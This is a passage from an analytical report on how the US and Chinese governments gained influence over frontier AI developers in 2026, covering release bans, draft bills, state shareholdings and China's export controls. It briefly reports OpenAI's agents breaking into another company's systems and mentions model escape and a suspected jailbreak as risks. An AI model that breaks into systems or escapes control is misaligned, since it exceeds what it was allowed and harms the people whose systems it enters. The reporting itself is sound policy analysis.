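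CAISI's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the centre, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Test results that pass through the White House first may still be sound, but outsiders have less reason to trust them, as does a company that has recently quarrelled with the president.

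The NSA's role qualifies the dependence explanation. Washington may be unable to build a frontier model, but it has experts who can judge what one does in code-breaking and network attacks. It can therefore say no to a company with some confidence, since refusing takes much less knowledge than doing the company's work. The request to pause research went further than a decision on release, because it concerned what the companies could investigate on their own computers.

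### Who would hold the power in law

Several proposals late in 2026 would replace informal pressure with a legal power. The most surprising comes from Anthropic, whose two best models the Commerce Department had restricted in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early private draft that the company had shared with members of Congress. The draft would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the department. It would also require outside evaluators to warn the department of certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

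Under the bill, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

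This bill would limit the government as well as the developers. If Commerce's June order counted as a suspension, the department could not have issued it on its own authority. It would have had to produce its evidence and persuade a judge that the suspected jailbreak could foreseeably lead to a billion-dollar attack, which it might have been able to do.

California went in the opposite direction on 18 November, when Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The state would also set baseline standards, with independent testing during training as well as before release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Testing during training might have caught the summer's incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google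 and Meta are all headquartered in California, so such a law would bind most leading American developers unless Congress overrode it.

The table compares the main arrangements and proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | The developer | Its own judgement, after an optional federal test | In force |
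| Export-control order | Commerce Department | Access by foreign nationals | Used in June, then reversed for Fable 5 |
| White House accord | The developer | Its own controls, with an auditor and a board committee | Signed, not legally binding |
| NSA review, as VandeHei describes it | The administration | Not public | Reported, unverified |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of very large harm | Private draft |
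| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency | Recommendations only |

A federal statute will be hard to pass while Trump is president. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast transcript by Rob Wiblin, counts at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats from January. A bill needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, which Wiblin thinks is possible for AI. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects narrower measures to do better, such as compulsory incident reports to Congress, protection for whistleblowers and a requirement to guard model weights against theft.

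### Whether the danger moved control to the state

The late-recognition account predicts that government control will expand suddenly once officials see what the models can do, while the step-by-step account predicts that conditions and vetoes will build up more slowly. There is a good case that one or both came true in 2026. In April nobody in Washington had a say in who received Mythos. By June Commerce had taken two models off the market, by July officials were reportedly choosing customers, and by the autumn the president had put an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* describes Washington as disengaged from overseeing the industry "until very recently". Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump created the Force when public alarm over catastrophic risks had grown too strong to ignore.

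If VandeHei is right about rejected models, some of the authority over release had already passed to the state. The order of events also resembles the Cairo Review's three stages of reporting, then permission, then classified work.

Demonstrated danger explains the size of the government's responses less well. The harshest public act, the June order, concerned a suspected flaw. In July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and the eventual public response was an accord that the companies could ignore without breaking any law. If demonstrated danger drove control, the July attack should have led to something stronger than the June order. The government may have responded more strongly in secret, but a theory that needs secret evidence for its best case is fairly weak.

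On the other reading, the government and the firms cooperated more, on the firms' terms. The companies choose their auditors, write their minimum standards and decide when to tell the government about an incident. A threat of unspecified consequences in October became talk of legal relief in November. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout argues that the companies use their own warnings of catastrophe to escape ordinary law. She notes that they have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator only for AI, and a bar on state laws.

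Anthropic's draft bill partly supports her view, since it would bar every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model and would override some state rules. But it would also require developers to submit to outside evaluators and report incidents, and Amodei had asked for a government power to block releases. A company that only wanted to be left alone would have done better to propose nothing. Anthropic also wanted a binding law and got a voluntary accord, which is odd if the firms were dictating terms.

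The arrangement suits the administration better than either of these readings suggests. A statute would give it more power on paper, but would also bring published standards, deadlines and judges, none of which come with an informal veto. Officials can press one company and spare another, and they can drop a restriction in three weeks without explaining themselves. Under the earlier rule, such a veto raises *s*, the share of a model's value that the state can use while the company stays private, with almost no legal difficulty or expense. It does little to raise *d*, the damage from a takeover, as long as researchers and investors hardly notice it. That would also explain why officials kept the reviews quiet, which VandeHei finds puzzling.

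The companies also benefit, because they avoid a licensing law, keep the ownership and the revenue, and share the blame with the government when they withhold a model. But they can't predict what the government will do. Anthropic had to withdraw two models overnight, Commerce lifted the ban on one of them within three weeks, and the company can't know what would trigger the next order. After such a year, it makes sense that Anthropic wants a judge between itself and the Commerce Department.

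Both the late-recognition and step-by-step accounts would be much stronger if the Force recommended by 12 February 2027 that incident reports be compulsory, and the administration then backed a law to require them. Compulsory reporting would fall well short of licensing, but the law would still apply if the White House changed its mind. If the Force proposes further voluntary practices instead, the government will still depend on companies to tell it when their agents have broken into something.

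## Government shareholdings and national champions

In 2026 officials gained influence over model releases without owning any part of the AI companies. In other industries, the Trump administration acquired shares in dozens of firms but in most cases got little formal power over them.

### From Intel to 41 companies

In August 2025 Trump called for Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chip maker Intel, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that the government would own a stake in the company. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*, Washington got 9.9 percent for $8.9 billion. It used money that Intel had already won, but not yet received, under the CHIPS Act and a defence programme called Secure Enclave. Intel described the holding as passive in its filing, and the government has no board seat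 and no governance or information rights.

The investment did very well. The government received 433.3 million shares, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*, so it paid about $20.50 for each. By April 2026 the holding was worth $36 billion, according to Bloomberg figures cited in The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

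Intel's directors don't seem to have felt free to refuse the government a stake. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes board papers that came to light in a shareholder lawsuit. A Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also mention that "rejection will have consequences", and that a friendly administration could help Intel with customers. These are Intel's own papers, and directors had some reason to record that they had no choice. The full meeting notes remain under seal at the company's request. Still, the administration has bought its stakes with companies' consent only in a thin sense.

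By December 2026 the Cato Institute had counted 41 companies in which the administration had acquired a stake, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato defines a stake broadly, including the "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which carries vetoes over some company decisions, and convertible preferred stock in the rare-earth producer MP Materials. It also includes warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) for 5 percent of Lithium Americas, which the government received for deferring loan payments. Cato counts each company once, however small the stake. Zeballos-Roig's *Trump cites his own Nvidia stock as a reason* gives a total of 49, presumably using different rules.

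The government has stakes in many companies but has put little money into most of them. In February the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that the government had committed about $10 billion to all its stakes, which leaves little more than $1 billion for companies other than Intel. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes a portfolio in minerals, nuclear energy and semiconductors, meant to reduce dependence on China and bring manufacturing home. Congress approved none of these purchases, though it had authorized the bank rescues of 2008. No frontier AI developer is publicly known to be in the portfolio.

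### The talk of stakes in AI developers

In the first days of June 2026, Senator Sanders, a socialist, proposed a 50 percent public stake in AI companies. That same week, the news site NOTUS reported that Trump's officials were considering stakes too. According to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026), Trump confirmed the report on 5 June to journalists aboard Air Force One and spoke of an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". He added that he and Sanders were not that far apart on economics.

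The idea had partly come from the industry. OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April policy paper, and CNBC reported that White House officials had been discussing shares with its chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. OpenAI would donate the shares, and a fund would pass the returns to American households. Later in June, Trump was still promoting the plan to the public by saying it would make people rich (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

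In early July the reported size of the gift was 5 percent, according to *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Mint reports that Altman also suggested that the other leading AI companies give the fund a similar share, so that OpenAI would not have given up equity while its competitors kept theirs.

Trump's position had hardened a little by October. He said he might consider deals with OpenAI and Anthropic like the one with Intel, but ruled out nationalizing the leading developers when a journalist asked him directly, according to Sen, in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*

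A 5 percent stake in a developer worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or a little under $400 for each of roughly 130 million American households. The fund could pay this only once, because it would have to sell the shares to do so. The government could accept a stake of that size as a donation, but owners would be unlikely to donate the half of the company that Senator Sanders's plan calls for, which would be worth $500 billion. The government would therefore have a constitutional duty to compensate them unless Congress found a way to collect the shares as a tax.

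### National champions

In mid-November the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen companies "AI national champions". *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026) describes the purpose as helping them sell abroad. Amazon and Microsoft were also likely to be on the list.

"National champion" normally means a company that a government favours over its domestic rivals, often with public money or part ownership. A list this long favours none of the big American firms over the others, though it might disadvantage a start-up that is not on it. Anthropic's likely inclusion is the oddest part, because the government would have been recommending the company to foreign customers while the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation still kept Claude out of covered defence work.

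The list was still a plan. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a separate programme for exporting American AI. It received 78 applications and selected 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* notes that selection brings government support but no guaranteed contracts. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese report, lists the support as priority handling of export licences, easier access to federal finance and diplomatic help with foreign buyers.

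Neither scheme, as reported, gives the government any shares. At about the same time, Commerce tightened its licence requirements for advanced chips going to foreign data centres. The department was offering companies faster licences while requiring them for more sales, which gives it considerable influence at almost no cost.

### The Nvidia idea

Nvidia designs the leading AI chips and is one of the most valuable companies in the world. The US government already takes part of its revenue from some sales to China. The share was 15 percent under an August 2025 deal, and a January 2026 rule made such a payment a condition of licences for the chips it covers. Trump has said he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that certain chips could not be sold "unless he gave the United States of America a cut".

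Trump discussed a government stake in Nvidia after Huang's brief departure. Huang resigned on 12 November over an affair with a Chinese technology executive whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang says he does not believe the suspicion. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, after senior officials assured it that he posed no security risk. That day Trump told CNBC that he "would've loved" a government stake but feared accusations of insider trading, apparently because he owns Nvidia shares. Sen puts Trump's holding at about 370,000 shares at the end of September, which would have been worth some $55 million in late November. The White House says outside managers control his investments.

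A day later Trump told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". On 1 December officials told the news site Semafor that people should take the idea seriously, but that Trump had not raised it with Nvidia.

Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) contrasts this with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's objection that Nvidia doesn't need government aid, but gives no date for his remark. Bessent seems to have made it on 27 August 2025, when he said that a stake was "not on the table" for that reason, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US not eyeing stake in Nvidia, Treasury Secretary Bessent says* (2025). He may therefore not have been responding to the new proposal.

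In the same interview Bessent said that the government might take stakes in other industries, such as shipbuilding, so his objection was not one of principle. Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Sees Nvidia, AMD China Agreements as a Model for Others* (2025) reports that two weeks earlier he had praised the government's 15 percent cut of chip sales as a model and asked "why not expand it?"

But his practical point is good. Intel needed money, and the government had grants it could convert into shares. Nvidia has had no equivalent grants. Its shares rose about 30 percent when Huang returned, adding about $1 trillion, so it was then worth around $4 trillion. Buying the same percentage of Nvidia as of Intel would cost some $400 billion, about 40 times what CSIS said the government had committed to its whole portfolio. Unless Congress appropriated an enormous sum, Nvidia would have to give the shares away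 or exchange them for something it wants, such as permission to export.

The table gives the state of each proposal in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What the government would get | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders, June | 50 percent of large AI developers | Proposal only |
| Trump's "partner" plan, June | Shares of unstated size, perhaps with payments to households | Talks, no announced deal |
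| OpenAI's offer, July | 5 percent, with similar stakes from rivals | Reported talks, no announced deal |
| Intel-style deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, October | Unstated | Trump "might consider" them |
| National champions, November | No shares | Reported plan |
| Nvidia stake, November and December | Unstated | Not yet raised with the company |

### What a small stake is worth to a government

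A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and the government already has a larger claim through taxation. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, a developer with $100 of taxable profit pays $21 and keeps $79, and a 5 percent shareholder has a claim on just under $4 of the $79. Raising the tax on developers' profits from 21 to 25 percent would bring in about the same amount.

For a president, the stake has two advantages over the tax. It can gain value long before the company has profits to tax, and frontier developers may not have any for some years. A president can also negotiate the stake himself, whereas only Congress can change the tax rate.

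A government stake would also give both the company and the government some political protection. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks a company might find a stake of 1, 2 or 5 percent cheaper than punitive regulation or an antitrust case. The company could tell the public that AI's profits don't go only to founders and investors, and the president could say he had won something for taxpayers.

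Shares on Intel's terms would give the government no authority over a model's release, weights or permitted uses. Even Senator Sanders's proposed 50 percent stake would let it block decisions but not pass them if all the other shareholders voted against it. The size of a stake is a poor guide to its power. The government's golden share in U.S. Steel let it stop the company from closing a plant, while its tenth of Intel carries no such right. A golden share in OpenAI could include a veto over releases, but reports of the OpenAI talks describe a fund and its returns and mention no veto.

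The conflict of interest that Huddleston and DeHaven describe could also affect decisions about model releases. If the government owned 5 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion, and blocking a new model cut the share price by a tenth, the government would lose $5 billion on paper. The Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 without any such loss to the Treasury. The sum is small relative to the federal budget, but a president who regularly boasts about the price of the government's Intel shares might mind the bad publicity.

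### The arguments for and against public ownership

Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued in May for nationalizing parts of the industry. *Who should own AI?*, a reply in The Business Times, sets out three reasons for nationalization: AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology, which states keep under control; a few firms could turn their economic power into political power; and the public deserves some of the returns because it paid for much of the early research and produced the data.

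These reasons support quite different policies. The claim about returns supports policies that raise income, such as a passive stake or a tax. The worry about danger supports government authority over what developers build and release, which non-voting shares do not provide. The worry about political power is a reason both for and against public ownership, which would take power from a few executives and give it to whoever holds office.

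The reply criticizes the nuclear comparison with the familiar argument that a state cannot restrict access to code and know-how as it can to uranium. It concedes that the case is strongest for the few most capable models, and even there it expects state ownership to make progress safer but slower.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) doubt that the two companies will ever make a lasting profit. Each model is expensive and soon outdated, the best models are much alike, which keeps prices down, and Chinese and open-source competitors give away models only a few months behind. Schneier and Sanders propose nationalization only if investors give up on the companies. The government should then, they argue, take over the research as national laboratories and run the computing like a water or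 power utility.

Under the takeover rule set out earlier, Schneier and Sanders' timing is clever. A crash would lower *c*, because bankrupt companies are cheap, and *d*, because the investors would already have gone and the researchers would have fewer places to go. Schneier and Sanders want civil-service pay and would let anyone dissatisfied leave, which would probably lose the team in a boom but is less reckless in a crash.

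But if free models are nearly as good, the case for the state running OpenAI is weaker, because it could download one of those instead. Schneier and Sanders would presumably answer that the value lies in the staff and the public accountability. Somebody would then have to pay for the computing. They point to the $200 billion that Congress already spends on research and development each year, but that money is spread over every field of science, and Congress has been unwilling to fund much smaller AI programmes. The condition had also not been met, because neither developer had collapsed, although investors were nervous about AI in the autumn and Nvidia's shares were still down about 17 percent for the year in late November.

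Kalash wants governments to take stakes in the companies while they are healthy, on strict terms. An independent fund would hold the shares, with voting rights capped or suspended. No ministry that regulates or buys AI could hold them. The companies would get no immunity from antitrust or liability law and no promise of rescue. The Intel stake is passive, as these terms require, but it fails the condition on who holds the shares, because the Commerce Department made the deal and also decides on chip export licences.

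His most useful suggestions have little to do with shares. In return for public money or computing power, the state could require a developer to keep critical services running and to put essential model infrastructure in escrow, where a third party would hold it in case the developer fails or withdraws. These conditions would do much more than a 5 percent shareholding to address the fear that a supplier might switch a system off.

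Adam Thierer rejects every version of government shareholding, including passive stakes. His commentary for R Street warns that it would damage competition and that officials with influence over a developer could put pressure on what its models say, which matters because people get information from them. He cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. The threat is a good reason to fear that officials would abuse such influence, but a weaker argument against shareholding in particular, since Carr used a licensing power and owned nothing. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general rules, and the tax arithmetic supports him if the aim is to share profits.

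### How the explanations fare

The government's shareholdings count against the idea that officials leave AI private because they believe in free markets. DeHaven told CBS News that the stakes are "antithetical to free enterprise", and the objection of Trump's own Treasury secretary to a stake in Nvidia was that the company did not need the money. Officials may still believe that private managers build better products, while wanting a share of the profits. That would fit both the terms of the Intel deal and Trump's answer on nationalization in October.

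Lindblom's account, in which governments must keep investors willing to invest, explains this better. A stake that leaves management alone is about the most a government can take without frightening them. Investors don't seem to have been frightened, since the Intel holding roughly quadrupled in value and Nvidia's shares rose more than 3 percent in premarket trading on the day of the Semafor report. Other news may explain these rises, and they are weak evidence of how investors would react to a real takeover, which is what jhallard worries about.

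Huang's return is the clearest evidence of dependence. Trump told CNBC that keeping Huang in charge was imperative for the American lead over China. A president who thinks an executive is that hard to replace has a strong reason to let him run the company. Trump's own shares complicate this evidence, because he stood to gain from the reinstatement whether or not he was right about Huang. Nvidia also makes chips rather than frontier models, so the episode is only indirect evidence about developers.

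OpenAI's offer looks cooperative, as the company reportedly hoped to strengthen its ties with the administration. Intel's deal also looked cooperative until the board papers came out. If OpenAI does give up a 5 percent stake, outsiders may not be able to tell for years whether the deal was cooperative.

The law seems to have influenced how the administration took stakes in companies more than what it wanted to achieve. By converting grants into shares with the companies' signed agreement, the administration avoided both a new statute and a claim for compensation. That may become harder in 2027, when Democrats control Congress and DeHaven expects them to investigate the stakes.

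The government's portfolio has grown step by step, from the dozen companies R Street counted in mid-2026 to the 41 Cato counted, even allowing for their different methods. In early December it still included no frontier AI developer, and the government had gained far more control in that field through an export order and a procurement ban than a passive stake would have given it. A golden share in a developer, with a veto over releases, would be a real change, and the administration has already written a golden share for a steel company.

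## China: a state that could take over and has not

By December 2026 the Chinese government held a stake in a frontier developer, while the US government was only discussing taking one. A state AI fund owns voting shares in DeepSeek, and several state-owned companies bought into the company's next funding round. But DeepSeek's founder still runs the company, and Beijing is not publicly known to have taken over any developer of frontier models.

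China is a hard test for the explanations that law or faith in free enterprise keeps AI private. Its constitution makes public ownership the mainstay of the economy, so officials have no principle against owning an AI company. The constitution also lets the state take private property in the public interest if it pays compensation, and Chinese courts, which accept the Communist Party's leadership, would be unlikely to block a seizure as the US Supreme Court did in 1952. If law or faith in free enterprise were the main reason, Beijing should have taken over its AI developers by now.

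### Who builds the models, and who pays

Alibaba and Tencent, two large technology groups, build some of China's best models (Qwen and Hunyuan) and can pay for them out of other businesses. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) have no such income. They are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

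DeepSeek's finances are the best documented. For years it refused outside capital and relied on High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In 2026 it began raising outside money to pay for computing capacity and better staff benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. Liang put in about 20 billion of the more than 50 billion yuan raised in the first outside round. Other investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, with no voting rights and a five-year lock-up. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* (2026) reports that the state AI fund was an exception, investing directly and keeping its voting rights.

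DeepSeek raised about twice as much in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* first reported who had invested, and Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relays the amounts.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | Over 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| National AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
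| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |

The jump from 2 to 27 percent is in state investors' share of the money raised, not of the company, so it is weaker evidence of a creeping takeover than it appears. State investors put about 28 billion yuan into the second round. If they bought at the valuation of about 500 billion yuan that Reuters reported in July, they got around 5 percent of DeepSeek, roughly the stake OpenAI reportedly offered the US government. The national fund's first billion yuan bought about 0.3 percent.

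The state may not have many votes either. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported that, according to company records, the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom are members of a partnership set up for the second round. If Liang manages that partnership as he does the earlier one, the two companies have little say. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, described even the first round as strengthening Liang's control.

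It is unclear whether the state pressed DeepSeek to accept its investment. The Information's sources say DeepSeek doubled the size of the funding round because the prices of advanced Nvidia chips were rising and the company feared an AI bubble. A company with those concerns would welcome almost any investor.

### What the state can do without owning

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need to seize companies because it has so many other ways to influence them. Beijing was using several of these methods in 2026.

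**Release.** Chinese developers already worked under content controls and a licensing regime at home. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of the most capable models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need an export licence if it met any of three conditions:

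1. its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
2. it has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights);
3. it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold, and only four had reached the size threshold. The ranking condition is much looser, because rankings disagree and officials can choose among them. While the draft was under discussion, exporters had to register any transfer of these technologies in advance. On 22 October an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

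The proposed export controls don't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that the ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source work and for data centres that Chinese companies run abroad. The controls may therefore be light. Still, Beijing published its thresholds and invited comments until 15 November (Shivam 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*), while Washington's testing framework remained unpublished.

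Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, began in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry examined the deal, then the state planning agency led a security review, and Beijing made Meta unwind the purchase. The October draft would require a licence for any such change of control, so a company could no longer avoid Beijing's control over its sale by moving abroad.

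**Staff.** Government agencies have told some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they need approval to travel abroad. Such limits usually apply to state employees and nuclear scientists, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. In September, officials began extending the limits to the spouses and children of some executives, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

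The same Ukrainian article mentions a report that the internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

Beijing has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, which Washington allows China to buy, to make companies use domestic alternatives. This hurts developers that are short of computing power. But the state cannot ration chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute through remote access to chips abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips.

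A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese developers' remote access to overseas computing. Losing all of that access could stretch the gap between major releases from about six months to more than a year, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with the Chinese chip designer Huawei, which relies on a state-backed factory to make its processors. The US rule may therefore be strengthening the Chinese government's hold over the developers.

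**State partners.** The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026) reports that the state-owned broker CITIC Securities, like the two telecom operators, invested in DeepSeek, and that DeepSeek had already hired the broker to prepare a stock market listing. The agency that supervises the largest state companies is also pressing them to build more computing capacity and support open-source projects.

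**Golden shares and party channels.** China also uses golden shares. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and took a seat on its board. ByteDance also trains AI models, but it was mainly known for its video and news apps, and the state was probably interested in their content. The national fund's stake in DeepSeek is even smaller, and the reports mention votes but no veto. Party channels leave much less of a public record. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not formally banned such trips.

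Together, these tools give a government most of what it would want from ownership. The obvious exception is control over daily decisions about what to train and how.

### Why Beijing might prefer to steer

The Cairo Review argues that the government deliberately leaves that work alone. China can compel cooperation more easily than the United States can, but compulsion does not produce a better model. The developers need elite engineers, paying customers, contact with foreign researchers and freedom to try different designs. A nationalized laboratory could therefore fall behind for much the same reasons jhallard gives, even with privileged access to state computing. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the phrase "managed pluralism", which suits a system where several companies compete within limits the state sets.

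The evidence on why China has left frontier AI in private hands is mostly indirect. Official plans emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay and letting people move between companies and research institutes. They also promise support for private firms. The party's "two unwavering principles" commit it to supporting both the public and the private economy.

The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, repeats that commitment and affirms that private firms are an important part of China's "socialist market economy". Under the law, officials may expropriate property only for the public interest, within their legal powers and with fair compensation. Private businesses must support the party's leadership. The law would not stop a determined government, because the party controls the legislature and the compensation rule itself allows for expropriation. It is better evidence of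 what Beijing wants investors to believe, after its campaign against technology companies from 2020 to 2023, than of limits on what the government can do.

Beijing's policies complicate the argument about talent. The Straits Times notes that travel limits could make recruiting harder for Chinese companies and lead ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers. Beijing's block on Nvidia chips also slows development. Officials evidently accept some damage to the laboratories for goals they value enough, such as secrecy or a domestic chip industry.

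The travel limits also matter for the dependence explanation. jhallard expects some staff to emigrate even if a state takes over the whole industry, but China can make that very hard. Closing the border to researchers would remove the fear of losing them to foreign rivals. The state still could not order them to have good ideas, and it would lose the competition between laboratories.

Under the takeover rule, even modest damage could be enough to deter a state that steers its developers well. Suppose that Beijing's steering already gives it 80 percent of a developer's value of 100, and that a takeover would cost only 2 because the law is no obstacle. The takeover would be worth (1 − *d*) × 100 − 2, which is less than 80 whenever *d*, the share of the value it destroys, is above 0.18. A state that could use only half of the value by steering would be deterred only if a takeover destroyed nearly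 half of the value.

The Cairo Review expects harsher measures if an indispensable company resists guidance, a model causes a serious incident or a crisis breaks out over Taiwan. Beijing might also act if American laboratories crossed a dangerous threshold first, or if its own developers depended too heavily on foreign computing power. Even then, it would probably start with tighter licences, compulsory access to models and closer ties to state companies, and formally expropriate firms only if those measures failed.

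### Private in name only?

Some Americans think Beijing has not left AI in private hands, because the companies effectively belong to the state. Dario Amodei's September essay, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, refers to "CCP-associated projects" pulling ahead if American developers slow down. Supporters of this view can point to a 2017 law that obliges Chinese organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. DeepSeek censors its answers to suit the government, and its staff need permission to travel. Manus's founders could not complete the sale of their company. In October 2026 the US government banned DeepSeek from its agencies.

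The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* disagrees, describing the companies that build China's most advanced models as civilian, with little or no link to the military. The later essay finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in the military industry and contrasts them with Anthropic, which had engineers working inside the NSA. On that measure, American developers are closer to their government than Chinese developers are to theirs.

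A lack of evidence is less informative in China, however. Much of what is known about Anthropic's military work came out through an American lawsuit, and DeepSeek, as an unlisted company, has no routine duty to disclose anything. The Chinese military could also use DeepSeek's openly published weights without the company's help, so finding its model in an army system would not show whether the company was involved.

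The phrase "private in name only" conflates two questions: whether a company pursues its own aims, and whether the state prevails when those aims conflict with the state's. Manus's founders tried to sell it to an American company, which no arm of the Chinese state would have done, so the aims were their own. Beijing then stopped the sale and, according to the Financial Times, barred two of the founders from leaving the country while it investigated. By October Manus had raised $500 million in new money, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026), so investors apparently still thought the business was worth owning.

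Moonshot's reliance on foreign data centres, at a time when Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese chips, also suggests that these are real private companies, though they do not seem able to count on winning an argument with the government. Anthropic could at least sue the US government, and it won one of its two cases.

DeepSeek's planned listing in Shanghai could provide better evidence. The prospectus would have to describe its main shareholders, customers and subsidies, which would show how much of its business comes from the state and who can outvote Liang. Decisions under the new export rules will also help, because if the ministry refuses a release that a developer wants and that poses no obvious danger, the companies have less freedom than their shareholder lists suggest. The clearest evidence of independence would be a developer that refused a government request without losing its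 licences or its founder, but no such case is public.

### What the comparison rules out

China shows that AI can stay private without constitutional limits or a principled objection to state ownership. Constitutional limits may still explain why Washington works through export orders and procurement bans, and the two governments may hold back for different reasons. Chinese officials may believe in competition for practical reasons, and the emphasis on mobility and pay suggests that some do. Frey's view is that central direction works best for countries catching up, but Beijing left China's best models to competing firms even though they were, according to Hindustan Times, about six months behind the American ones. Perhaps six months is too close to the frontier to count as catching up.

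Late recognition is also a poor explanation for China, which published a national plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. The price of a takeover is not prohibitive either. At 500 billion yuan, or about $75 billion, DeepSeek would cost much less than Amazon's planned capital spending for one year. The market constraint matters somewhat for the unprofitable start-ups, which need steady new funding, but state investors could provide much of it and have begun to.

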